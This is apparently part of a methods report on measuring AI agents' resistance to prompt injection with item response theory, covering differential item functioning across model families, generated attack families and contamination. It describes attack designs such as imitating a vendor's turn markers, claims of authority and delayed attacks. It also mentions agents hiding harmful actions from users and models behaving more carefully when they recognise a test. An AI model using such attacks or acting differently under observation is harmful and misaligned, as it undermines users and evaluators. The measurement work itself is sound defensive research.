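Maeda and Lu write that DIF analysis needs hundreds or thousands of test takers per group for each item. Their own study covers 42,180 English and mathematics items for American school pupils, and its comparison of boys and girls had an average of about 1,300 of each per item. An agent benchmark might have five models from one developer, and school testers rarely work with groups that small. With five agents per family and one run each, an odds ratio would have to be about 15 to be statistically significant.

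Models from one developer are not independent observations. They may share training data, a base model or a safety procedure, so 11 Anthropic models may provide little more evidence than three or four unrelated ones. This matters more for predicting how the developer's next model will behave than for describing those 11.

Running each agent more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the 50 results in each row of the worked example came from five agents run ten times each, and repeated runs of one agent had a correlation of 0.4. The standard error would rise from 0.8 to about 1.7, and the interval would run from −6.3 to 0.4. Because the interval includes zero, the DIF would count as negligible under the ETS rule, although the estimate would still be −2.9. With so few agents, a "negligible" rating can mean just that the estimate is too imprecise to show how large the DIF is.

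Sühr and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this when they treated repeated runs of one language model as a population. Unless they assigned personas or fixed the first answer, the model's answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

### Anchors

If every attack were one unit stronger against one model family, the results would be the same as if all of that family's agents were one unit less resistant, and no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations. Analysts therefore assume that certain items, called anchors, work the same way in both families, and any DIF they find is relative to those anchors.

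Anchors that work differently on the two families can make unbiased attacks look biased. Suppose two families are equally resistant, but half of the 20 anchors are 1.25 units stronger against the focal family. The focal family's estimated θ will be about 0.6 too low. Attacks that work identically on both families will then seem weaker against the focal family, by about 1.5 points on the delta scale. An analyst might delete these unbiased attacks and keep the faulty anchors.

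A common remedy, purification, starts with all the items as anchors, removes those with the most DIF, re-estimates θ from the rest, and repeats. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this three times on each of five capability benchmarks, keeping the half of the items with the least DIF. Purification can fail if most items favour the same family, because the items without DIF then appear to have it. Stewart and colleagues avoided it because they couldn't establish that it would work with 21 and 11 models.

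In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models mathematics problems (MGSM) in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions (Global MMLU) in seven. They therefore compared language versions of the same question rather than families of models, and none of the questions was an attack. As anchors, they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. Relative to these anchors, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the remaining knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English.

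These shares cover only the less stable three quarters of each benchmark. If none of the anchors had DIF, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to be the same. An attack benchmark could change in similar ways when testers translate it or move it to another scaffold.

Dhar and colleagues also found that item difficulty was much more stable across languages than discrimination. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement between languages on the mathematics problems was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination under the 2PL. Discrimination was too unstable for them to find anchors, so they tested only for shifts in difficulty. If attacks behave the same way, difficulty estimates (b) from one family of agents will be more useful for another family than discrimination estimates (a).

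A tester could choose anchor attacks before seeing any results, for example plain requests that avoid every vendor's special formatting. The anchors may still be unfair, but the choice won't depend on noise in the results. Anchors can also change over time as developers train against them, which matters when linking editions of a test.

### A single new version

Developers most often want to compare a new version of a model with the old one, which leaves only one member in the focal group. Suppose the new version has θ = 1.5 and faces an attack with a = 1 and b = −0.5, which it should withstand 88% of the time. One failure is weak evidence of differential item functioning, because even a version that fits the item response model perfectly would fail to withstand about 24 of 200 such attacks.

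If the version withstands only 4 of 20 runs, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But earlier agents also deviated from the curve. Suppose their log-odds of resisting a given attack scattered around the predicted value with a standard deviation of 1. The new version is 3.4 units below its predicted value, or about three standard deviations once sampling error is included, which would be unusual even given that scatter.

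The developer can also compare the two versions directly. If the log-odds of resisting rose by 1.0 on the anchors but fell by 0.5 on urgent notices, the new version is more resistant overall but has a weakness to urgent notices of 1.5 log-odds units relative to the anchors. This is a useful warning about one model, but it doesn't show whether the developer's next model will have the same weakness.

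*Latent space* models look for patterns in such deviations. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies one to 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning. It places models and items in a shared space, where a model is more likely to answer nearby items correctly than its overall ability and the items' difficulty would suggest. Two models differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logic puzzle. A similar map of attacks could show that a new version is vulnerable to a cluster of related attacks, without requiring a group of similar models. But an analyst would first need results from enough agents to place the attacks on the map.

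### What hierarchical models can recover

A hierarchical model estimates all the families' deviations together instead of testing each attack separately. It gives attack i the difficulty bᵢ + δᵢf against family f, and assumes that the deviations δ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation τ estimated from the data. The model pulls uncertain deviations towards zero, so the estimates for small, noisy groups also draw on data from the other groups.

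In the worked example, the attack was 1.25 units stronger against the focal family, with a standard error of 0.34 if all the results were independent. If τ = 0.5, the hierarchical estimate is 0.86. With ten correlated runs per agent, the standard error rises to 0.73 and the hierarchical estimate falls to 0.40.

Such a model can estimate the typical size of family deviations fairly well if there are hundreds of attacks, because each attack contributes to the estimate of τ. It can also estimate a family's average deviation across attacks that share a template, even when the data are too noisy to estimate the deviation for each attack. Zheng and Yang used a close relative of this model, with a penalty that acts like a normal prior with τ = 1. They had between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, from five families, including Llama and Qwen. When they estimated the deviations separately in two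 halves of the data with no model owners in common, the estimates correlated at 0.31 to 0.59. Capability benchmarks therefore do contain family-specific items, though individual estimates are noisy.

A hierarchical model can't distinguish a family that is less resistant from one against which all attacks are stronger. Assuming that the family's deviations in attack strength average zero attributes any overall difference to resistance, but the data can't test that assumption. The model also can't separate a family's deviation from an agent's own when the family has only one member. If the analyst assumes that family differences account for a quarter of the variance in deviations, the model will assign a quarter of any deviation to the family, however many runs the agent completes. Five families are also too few to show how much a sixth might differ.

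### A template that imitates one vendor's format

Vendors train chat models on text with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and these markers differ between vendors. An attacker can imitate one vendor's markers so that a planted instruction resembles a message from the developer. This might fool that vendor's agents but not others, which might process the markers as odd punctuation. The attack template would then show DIF against that vendor's model family.

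A red-teaming competition provides some evidence of differential item functioning between model families. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Imitating syntax and delimiters was among the three most successful strategies against both GPT and Claude models, but not against open-weight models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison doesn't match the models on resistance and participants chose which strategies to try where.

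If a bank contains only one vendor's format, it will underestimate the resistance of that vendor's agents relative to others. A tester can fix this by defining the item as "an imitation of the target's own format" and adapting the markers to each agent, so that every agent faces the same kind of attack. Any remaining DIF would suggest a difference in security, with one vendor protecting its format less well than another.

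### A judge that errs more on one family

DIF can also come from the judge. In the earlier example of judge error, two equally vulnerable agents got attack success rates (ASRs) of 2.8% and 6.7% because the judge misclassified one agent's refusals more often. If the same error rates applied to two model families, the odds ratio between them would be about 2.5, or 2.2 points on the delta scale, which would count as large DIF in a large sample.

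A DIF test can detect that a judge misreads one model family's responses if the error affects only a few attacks. If it affects nearly all of them, it lowers the family's estimated θ. The test then compares that family's agents with agents that really are less resistant, and finds little DIF. Finding little DIF is therefore not evidence that the judge is fair.

Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models using two judges, one of which was an OpenAI model. They didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's classifier, so the judges may partly explain why 13 items were flagged.

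A scoring rule can also combine two behaviours that vary separately. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply passed a language model's check, which mainly tested whether the reply hid what had happened. Among runs where the agent took the harmful action, the reply passed the check in 24% for Claude Opus 4.5, 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These gaps could come from differences in what the agents told the user or from errors by the judge, and the pass rates alone can't separate the two.

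### Attacks kept because they beat particular agents

Like b3, many banks contain only attacks that have already worked on some agent. The largest example comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and that over 60,000 succeeded. The attempts included direct chat attacks and indirect injections. For each pairing of agent and scenario, they kept up to five successful attacks that also passed a stricter judge. The resulting Agent Red Teaming benchmark has 4,700 attacks, which they ran on 19 models.

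Each agent could contribute at most 220 attacks, and the total is high enough that nearly every agent must have come close to that limit. The limit keeps one very weak agent from dominating the bank, but it doesn't balance the families. The results table in Gray Swan (2025) lists six OpenAI models, one xAI model and seven anonymous models among the 22 agents. The six OpenAI models must have contributed between 1,180 and 1,320 attacks, at least a quarter of the bank, while the xAI model contributed no more than 220.

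The imbalance matters because Zou and colleagues found that models from the same provider had similar weaknesses. For instance, attacks found on GPT-4o tended to work on GPT-4.5. A new OpenAI model would therefore face many attacks tailored to related models, while a model from a company outside the competition would face none and could have a lower ASR even if the two were equally resistant.

Participants also divided their effort unevenly, holding 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13,958 with o3. They had weeks of practice by the time o3 was added, and Zou and colleagues note that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

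The selection effect is easier to estimate in Dziemian and colleagues' newer bank, which has 2,679 attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. Only 44 were found on Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers ran the whole bank on every model, Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least half of the attacks found on Claude models worked again on the same model, so at least 22 of the 67 successes probably came from those 44 attacks. Without those 44 attacks, the ASR of Opus 4.5 would be 1.7% or lower. An equally resistant model would therefore look less vulnerable by about a third or more only because it was not in the competition.

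To compare two agents fairly, a tester can leave out the attacks found on either agent or its close relatives, but the remaining attacks may be too weak. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, whereas the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. A better attack bank would contain equal numbers of strong attacks developed against each model family. Rerunning each attack before keeping it would also remove those that succeeded once by luck, but not those that work especially well on one family.

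### When to remove an item

The right response to DIF depends on its cause. If the judge's errors caused it, the tester should score the runs again. If the software failed to deliver the attack to one family, the tester should drop or repeat those runs. Neither problem reflects a difference in resistance. But if a family is weak to a particular template, the tester should keep the template, because deleting it would remove a real vulnerability from the results.

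School testers face a similar choice. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of school-test items and found that many of the words driving the predictions belonged to minor topics the test was meant to cover. If one group of pupils is weaker at such a topic, the DIF reflects a real difference in what they know, and deleting the items would narrow the test.

Deleting items can also change rankings. When Zheng and Yang scored models only on the half of the items with the least DIF, the overall ranking hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped places. With random halves of the same benchmarks, 11–25% of such pairs did. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Zheng and Yang warn that low DIF doesn't make the reduced test a better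 measure or justify removing the other items.

A tester can instead keep the attack and give it a separate difficulty for the affected family. The attack then no longer distorts the common scale, but it still counts towards that family's expected ASR. Suppose an agent has θ = 1 and a bank contains 100 attacks, five of which have b = 0 for other families but b = 1.25 for this agent's family. The agent fails these five 56% of the time instead of 27%. This raises its average ASR by only about 1.5 points but doubles the success rate of an attacker who sends only those five.

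The agent's developer needs to know about such a weakness, but a public list of each family's weak points would also help attackers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, which had all worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models.

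## Generated item families

Testers built the attack banks described so far one attack at a time, and had to run each attack on many agents to learn how strong it was. School examiners have a similar problem, because they constantly need new questions and have to try each one on pupils. One solution is automatic item generation, in which the examiner designs a kind of question once, a computer produces many versions, and the analyst estimates the difficulty of the whole group instead of each version. In this section, a family is a group of attacks generated this way, not a group of related models.

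### Radicals and incidentals

Gierl and Lai's *Module 34 Automated Item Generation* describes three steps for generating test items. First, test developers write an item model, a template that marks which parts of a question can change. They then collect and organise content for those parts. Finally, a program combines the content into new items, sometimes thousands from one item model.

The parts of an item that should change its difficulty are called radicals, and the parts that should not are called incidentals. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) gives the example of a statistics question in which the need to apply Bayes' rule is a radical and the story around the numbers is an incidental. Items with the same radicals form a family.

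A tester can divide up an attack on an agent in the same way, at the level of its design:

| Feature | Intended role | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the attacker's goal requires | Radical | One tool call or three |
| Placement | Radical | First or third document the agent opens |
| Justification for the request | Radical | None or a claim of authority |
| Names of people and companies | Incidental | Drawn from a list |
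| Dates and amounts | Incidental | Drawn from a range |
| Harmless text around the attack | Incidental | Any of several ordinary documents |

The three radicals have two values each, which gives eight families. Each family can have as many members as the lists of names, dates and documents allow.

Features that the designer intends as incidental can still affect how often an attack succeeds. When Debenedetti and colleagues' attack addressed the user by the wrong name, its success rate against GPT-4o fell by about half, a change of about one unit in log-odds. In ASB, capital letters determined where the attacker's tool appeared in an alphabetical list, which strongly affected one agent.

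Radicals need testing too. Rashidi kept the attacker's goal and the placement fixed in 20 scenarios and varied the justification. GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instruction in 25% of runs when it was a plain request, 60% when it included a claim of authority and 75% when it included a new role for the agent. Rashidi compared the other wordings only with the claim of authority and found no significant difference. But comparing the plain request with the new role (5 successful attacks against 15) gives a p-value of about 0.004, or 0.02 after correction for all six comparisons among the four wordings. The justification is therefore probably a radical, at least for this model.

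### The spread within a family

Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, allow for differences between items from the same family. For the difficulty b, the family model is:

bᵢ ~ N(μ_f, τ_f²)

Here μ_f is the average difficulty of family f, and τ_f is the standard deviation of its members' difficulties. If τ_f is zero, the incidentals have no effect and any member can replace any other. Geerlings and colleagues let the discrimination a vary within a family as well.

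To score an agent on a new attack, the tester needs the chance that the agent withstands a randomly generated member of the family. Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, call this the family expected response function. It is the ordinary response curve averaged over the family's difficulties:

P_f(θ) = ∫ σ(θ − b) · N(b; μ_f, τ_f²) db

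An agent whose θ is two units above μ_f withstands an attack of average difficulty 88% of the time. It withstands a random attack from the family 87% of the time if τ_f = 0.5 and 81% of the time if τ_f = 1.5. A tester who ignored a spread of 1.5 and used the ordinary curve to estimate θ from the 81% rate would place the agent only 1.45 units above μ_f, and running more attacks would not correct this error.

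Families could help with the shortage of agents. Under ideal conditions, 29 agents estimate the difficulty of a single attack with a standard error of about 0.40. If the same agents each face 40 members of a family with τ_f = 0.5, the standard error of μ_f is about 0.10. In practice, some agents resist the whole family better or worse than expected from their θ. If these deviations have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of μ_f rises to about 0.18, which is still less than half the standard error for a single attack.

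In simulations with 500 or 1,000 test takers, Geerlings and colleagues compared 10 items per family with 20, giving each test taker one item from each family. With 20, each item received fewer answers, so the estimates for individual items were worse, but the estimates for families were generally better. A tester who has a fixed number of runs and wants to calibrate a family should therefore usually run more of its members rather than repeat a few.

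### Predicting difficulty from features

The linear logistic test model (LLTM), which Fischer published in 1973, goes a step further and predicts an item's difficulty from its features. It extends the Rasch model with the equation:

bᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ ηⱼ

The weight qᵢⱼ is the number of times feature j occurs in item i, and ηⱼ (eta) is how much each occurrence adds to the item's difficulty. The analyst sets the weights in advance and estimates the ηs from the results.

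In an invented example, a one-step attack in the first document, with no justification, has b = −1. Adding a claim of authority raises b by 1.5, moving the attack to the third document lowers it by 0.8, and requiring two more steps lowers it by 0.6. A one-step attack in the third document with a claim of authority therefore has b = −0.3, and an agent with θ = 1 withstands it 79% of the time. These four numbers give b for all eight families in the table, including any that no agent has faced.

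*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) reviews how well such predictions have worked. Fischer predicted the difficulty of 29 calculus questions from eight operations, such as the quotient rule. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the difficulties from an ordinary Rasch model. That is a good result, but the prediction errors still had a standard deviation about half that of the difficulties. Errors for new questions would probably be larger, because Fischer fitted eight effects to only 29 questions.

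The model has also failed because it left out features that had not been considered important. In a university statistics exam, the operations students had to perform did not adequately explain how difficult the questions were. The model fitted as well as the Rasch model only after Kubinger added features such as the length of the text and the question's position in the booklet. On a German reading test, the missing features included the number of answer options. An attack designer could easily make the same mistake by recording the justification and the number of steps but not the length of the document.

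Geerlings and colleagues combined the two approaches in a model that predicts each family's average difficulty from its radicals and lets individual items vary around that average. They fitted it to results from 1,350 children on 33 picture puzzles, which formed 11 families of three. Each puzzle showed how one figure changed into another, and the child had to apply the same change to a third. Puzzles with more transformations or more picture elements were harder. But these two radicals alone predicted the wrong average for four of the 11 families, so Geerlings and colleagues rejected that version of the model. An incomplete list of radicals also makes items in a family look less alike than they are. The standard deviation within families was about 0.35 when each family had its own average, but 0.53 when the two radicals had to explain nearly all of the averages.

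The LLTM may fit attacks on agents less well than it fits puzzles. It adds the effects of features together, but a claim of authority has no effect if the agent never reads the attack, so the tester should model exposure separately. The LLTM also assumes that a feature has the same effect on every agent, but agents in *LongPIBench* differed greatly in their response to authority.

### Using new attacks without recalibration

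In an invented example, an agent faces 40 fresh attacks, all with a = 1, from a family whose average difficulty is known. Each attack provides information of about 0.2, which gives a total of 8 and a standard error for θ of about 0.35. The tester doesn't know the difficulty of the individual attacks, only that they scatter around μ_f with standard deviation τ. The average of 40 such deviations has a standard deviation of τ/√40, so the total error is roughly:

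√(1/8 + τ²/40)

| Within-family spread τ | Error from unknown difficulties | Total error in θ | Attacks needed to bring the total down to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 42 |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 58 |

A spread of 0.5 therefore adds almost nothing to the error, while a spread of 1.5 increases it by a fifth. The calculation assumes the tester uses the family expected response function, which avoids the bias described above.

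Human tests suggest that difficulty can vary little within a family. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning Within Antonym and Analogy Variant Families* (Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan, 2002) examined vocabulary and analogy questions from the Graduate Record Examinations, an American admissions test. Questions from the same template had very similar difficulties. In a simulation, scoring people with only the family's parameters reduced precision by less than 10%.

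A tester can estimate the spread for attacks with a pilot study. Suppose one agent faces each of 20 attacks from a family 50 times, and the average ASR is 20%. If the attacks were equally strong, their ASRs would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, about 10.6 points remain after subtracting the variance due to chance, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.66. The tester should repeat this on several agents, because incidentals that hardly affect one agent may matter to another. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) develops more formal checks of whether items from one item model are interchangeable.

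The family's average difficulty also has to be estimated precisely. If μ_f has a standard error of 0.18, as in the calibration with 29 agents, the total error for τ = 0.5 rises from 0.36 to 0.40. Generating more attacks from the same family can't reduce the error from μ_f, but that error cancels out when the tester compares two agents on that family. If both agents also face the same 40 attacks, most of the error from the unknown difficulties of individual attacks cancels out too.

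New attacks can therefore be used immediately if a pilot has shown that τ is small, enough agents have been tested on the family to estimate μ_f precisely, and the generator still draws names, dates and documents from the same lists. Geerlings and colleagues suggest that an adaptive test could then choose a family, generate a new item from it and score the item with the family's parameters. New items would also help show whether an agent has merely learned the published ones.

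A new scaffold is a reason to recalibrate. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in INFUSE's simple command-line scaffold and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of the original successes might also have failed on a second run in the original scaffold, so the change of scaffold probably explains only part of the drop. The share that succeeded again ranged from 9% to 36% across combinations of model and tool, so a single correction for each tool may not be enough.

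### Attacks written by language models

Several recent benchmarks generate attack scenarios from a structured design. In INFUSE, each of the 56 attacks has a template, a list of places where it fits, one of four ways of inserting it (before, after, within or instead of the existing text) and an automatic check for success. This structure is close to an item model, although each attack has its own goal.

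*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) relies more on language models. They read an agent's system prompt and list of tools, then write user goals, requests and simulated tool responses. A second stage turns these ordinary scenarios into attacks by changing the tool responses, and people check the results. Each attack keeps the original scenario's task, which makes it easier to see what the attack changed.

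*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, comes closest to separating radicals from incidentals. It classifies scenarios by attack pattern and by the type of document that contains the attack. Its weak attacks give a direct instruction, while its strong ones use fake approvals, false urgency or altered manuals in similar settings. The benchmark also includes genuinely approved changes, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything. The labels "weak" and "strong" describe how the attacks were designed, and only test results can show whether the strong ones have a higher b.

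No published study appears to have estimated μ_f and τ_f for families of attacks on agents. The AgentDojo response matrix could provide a first estimate, because many of its items share an attacker's goal and differ in the user's task, which would be the incidental.

Language models make items easy to generate, but *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) points out that this moves the bottleneck to screening and review. Faulty attacks in a generated family, such as GPT-4's incomplete drafts for InjecAgent, would look very weak and increase the spread within the family.

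Stanford AIMS Lab describes three further problems with items written by language models. One is a narrow range of difficulty, because models tend to write typical examples and few extreme ones. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) notes that an adaptive test needs enough items at every difficulty level. Asking the generator for "hard" attacks may not help, since examiners normally learn how hard a question is by trying it on people.

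Generated items tend to repeat a few patterns. A bank of 10,000 attacks might contain only a few dozen distinct ideas, so it is safer to group similar attacks and treat each group as a testlet.

The generator may also be related to the model under test. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a model may avoid its own blind spots when it writes test items, which would make it and its close relatives look better than they are. Attack items could instead make them look worse, if a model is especially good at writing text that persuades models like itself. InjecAgent has this problem because GPT-4 helped write its cases and was then tested on them. A tester can check for the bias by using generators from several developers and seeing whether agents do unusually well or badly against attacks written by their own developer's model.

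To decide whether generated items can stand in for human ones, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests pairing each of 20 to 50 human-written items with a generated item on the same content. If the two sets of difficulties correlate above 0.8, the tester can use the generated items after correcting for any constant difference in difficulty. The textbook doesn't derive the threshold, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. There are several reasons not to rely on it alone:

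- With 20 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.92.
- Even a true correlation of 0.8 leaves prediction errors with 60% of the standard deviation of the difficulties.
- The generated items could correlate perfectly with the human ones but cover only a third of their range, which a constant correction can't fix.
- Noise lowers the correlation. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.7 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.40, two sets of items with identical difficulties would correlate at only about 0.75 and fail the test.

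A plot of the paired difficulties, with their standard errors, would reveal most of these problems.

### Attacks optimised against one agent

The family model assumes the members of a family are exchangeable, which means the tester has no reason, before seeing results, to expect one member to be stronger than another. This assumption is reasonable if a program draws the names and dates at random, but not if an attacker has tried many versions on an agent and kept the one that worked best.

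Suppose a family has μ_f = 0 and τ_f = 0.5, and each attack's difficulty for a particular agent varies around its general difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.8. An attacker generates 100 members, measures exactly how difficult each is for agent X to withstand, and keeps the most difficult. On average, that attack has a difficulty of about 2.4 for X but only about 0.7 for other agents, because most of its extra difficulty comes from X's particular weaknesses. If X has θ = 2, it withstands an attack of average difficulty 88% of the time and the selected one 41% of the time. Another agent with the same θ withstands the selected attack 79% of the time.

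Scoring the selected attack as an ordinary family member would therefore underestimate X's θ. Adding it to the family's calibration data would also distort μ_f and τ_f, by an amount that depends on which agents the attackers targeted.

*RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, calls attacks "static" if the attacker chooses them independently of the defended model, and gives InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn as examples. Static attacks can form a family, but the family's spread won't necessarily be small. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, by contrast, participants saw the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger before they wrote anything, and they could try again after a failure. Each successful attack therefore reflects what its author learned about one agent, even if it looks like another attack from the same scenario.

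A family calibrated on static attacks predicts how an agent will do against more attacks of the same kind, but not necessarily against an adaptive attacker. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, similarly argues that fixed test sets measure robustness to a "frozen distribution" that an adaptive attacker need not follow. Generating thousands of new members from the same design doesn't remove this limitation.

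Testers can still apply the family model to adaptive attacks if they treat each item as a complete search by a fixed attacker with a fixed budget. The budget and the type of goal are radicals, while the attacking program's random starting point and the names in the scenario are incidentals. Each agent faces different wording, but the searches are exchangeable because the tester fixed the procedure before seeing how any agent responded.

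## Contamination by published attacks

A new model can withstand a published attack without being harder to attack in general. Its developer may have trained it on that attack, or its training data may have included a web page with the attack's wording. In item response terms, the published attack has become weaker against newer models, while unpublished attacks are as strong as before. A tester who keeps using the published attack's old difficulty estimate will overestimate the newer models' resistance.

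Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count prior access to test material as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score without the ability the test is meant to measure. They write mainly about capability benchmarks, where the leaked material is the answers. In a security test, the right response to every attack is to ignore it, so the answer is no secret, and the leaked information is what the attacks look like. A model that knows what AgentDojo's attacks look like can ignore them without working out who is making each request.

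### Leaked items, defensive training and test recognition

Items can leak into training data by accident, for instance when a developer collects text from public code repositories. The developer may never find out, and outsiders usually can't check.

In defensive training, a developer deliberately trains a model to ignore public attack templates. This is sensible, because attackers can copy those templates too. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tried 89 templates on 28 models. Several of the most effective had been public since at least 2023, and the best templates, in their original wording, worked on up to 30% of the models, so publication alone doesn't make every model immune. Success rates ranged from 72.4% against Grok 4 to zero against Claude Sonnet 4, but these results can't show whether the resistant models had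 learned the templates or were resistant in general.

Defensive training distorts the estimate of θ if the resistance doesn't extend to new attacks. Suppose a model withstands 95% of public attacks and 80% of new ones. Its 5% ASR on public attacks is accurate for an attacker who copies public templates, but an attacker who writes new ones will succeed 20% of the time.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, perhaps because the mock company and its five employees look artificial, and behave more carefully than it would in real use. Angulo and colleagues leave this out of their taxonomy because no information about the answers has leaked, but it can still lower the ASR. Using new attacks in the same mock company won't reveal the problem, since the model would recognise those as a test too. A tester would have to change the surroundings, for example by planting the same attacks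 in copies of real mailboxes.

### Comparing public and fresh attacks

The main test for contamination compares public attacks with new attacks from the same item families, generated from the same designs. The public attacks might have been weaker from the start, so the tester also runs both sets on models trained before publication and subtracts the gap on those models from the gap on the model being tested. The percentages below are invented.

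| Agent | Public attacks withstood | Fresh attacks withstood | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 95% | 80% | 1.56 |
| Older models | 62% | 60% | 0.08 |

The new model's gap of 1.56 exceeds the older models' gap of 0.08 by about 1.47, allowing for rounding. If the new model had the older models' gap, it would have withstood about 81% of the public attacks instead of 95%.

Log-odds are better than percentage points here because, under the Rasch model, a difference in attack strength shifts every agent's log-odds by the same amount. An advantage of one log-odds unit raises a resistance rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. Subtracting percentages would therefore mix up the effect of contamination with differences in the agents' starting resistance rates.

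If each percentage comes from 200 independent attacks, the excess has a standard error of 0.42 and a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 2.3. With 50 attacks each, the interval would include zero. Even 200 are too few when a model resists nearly every attack. For example, a model that fails 1 of 200 public attacks and 4 of 200 fresh ones has a gap of 1.40 with a standard error of 1.12.

The older models also differ from one another, so a single one is a poor baseline. If there are ten older models and their true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the excess is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, compared with 3.5 if only sampling error is counted.

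A difference in discrimination between the public and fresh attacks could produce the same numbers without any contamination. If the public attacks separated agents about 2.5 times as sharply as the fresh ones, the gap would grow from 0.08 to 1.56 because the new model is more resistant. Attacks from the same family should have similar discriminations, but the tester should check this on older models that span a range of θ.

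Suitable older models are hard to find. AgentDojo appeared in 2024, and many earlier models were too poor at using tools to carry out the attacker's goal. The best baseline is a copy of the new model without the suspected training, but usually only the developer has one. A benchmark's designers can avoid much of this trouble by generating all the attacks at once, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. The two halves then have the same expected difficulty for any model that hasn't seen the public half.

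Fresh attacks from the same family can still fail to reveal the effect of defensive training. A model that has learned to ignore a template may ignore every new attack that uses it, even when the names and dates change. It would then resist public and fresh attacks equally well, but might fail if the template changed. To detect this, the tester also needs new templates. These will differ in strength from the old ones, which makes the baseline models even more important.

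Fresh test items can hide nearly all of an attack detector's weakness if they come from the same sources as its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors on 18 collections of malicious and harmless text, using the internal activations of language models. The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious text above a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.997 on new texts from the training collections, but 0.912 on texts from a collection left out of training.

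### How far trained resistance extends

No 2026 study appears to have run the full comparison on an agent benchmark. Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) come closest in *TRACER*, which uses a small model that solves school mathematics problems. They trained the model to keep its correct answers when a retrieved document contained false reasoning, a false answer or an instruction to ignore its earlier work, then tested it on the original attack templates and on paraphrases it had not seen.

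| Model | ASR, original templates | ASR, new paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| After training | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The excess is 0.66 in log-odds. If the tests with paraphrases were about as large as those with the original templates, the standard error is roughly 0.5, so the excess may not be real. Either way, about four fifths of the improvement in log-odds carried over to the paraphrases.

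Much less of the improvement carried over when the attacks arrived by another route. Mishra and colleagues also tested six snapshots trained only on attacks in follow-up messages. Attacks succeeded 18% of the time in these messages and 53% of the time when the same text appeared in a retrieved document. But the untrained model was also more vulnerable to attacks in documents (65.5%, against 41.4% in messages), which accounts for about 60% of the trained snapshots' gap in log-odds and leaves an excess of about 0.65. In log-odds, less than half of the improvement on follow-up messages carried over to documents.

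For agents, much of the evidence concerns Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that the training data for SecAlign, the underlying method, cover a narrow range of attacks, mostly orders to override earlier instructions and imitations of delimiters. Such defences can come to rely on surface cues and reject harmless text that contains a suspicious word. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), *SecPO* (2026) and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) each compare Meta-SecAlign's results on AgentDojo's usual attacks with its results on something newer.

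| Newer test | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on the newer test | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 1.9% | 9.0% | Longer tasks in new environments |
| Part of DTaP, a platform that imitates common workplace software | 2.2% | 33.3% | New environments and attacks |
| Delayed attacks in AgentDojo | 0.0% | 11.8% | The attack waits for a later message from the user |

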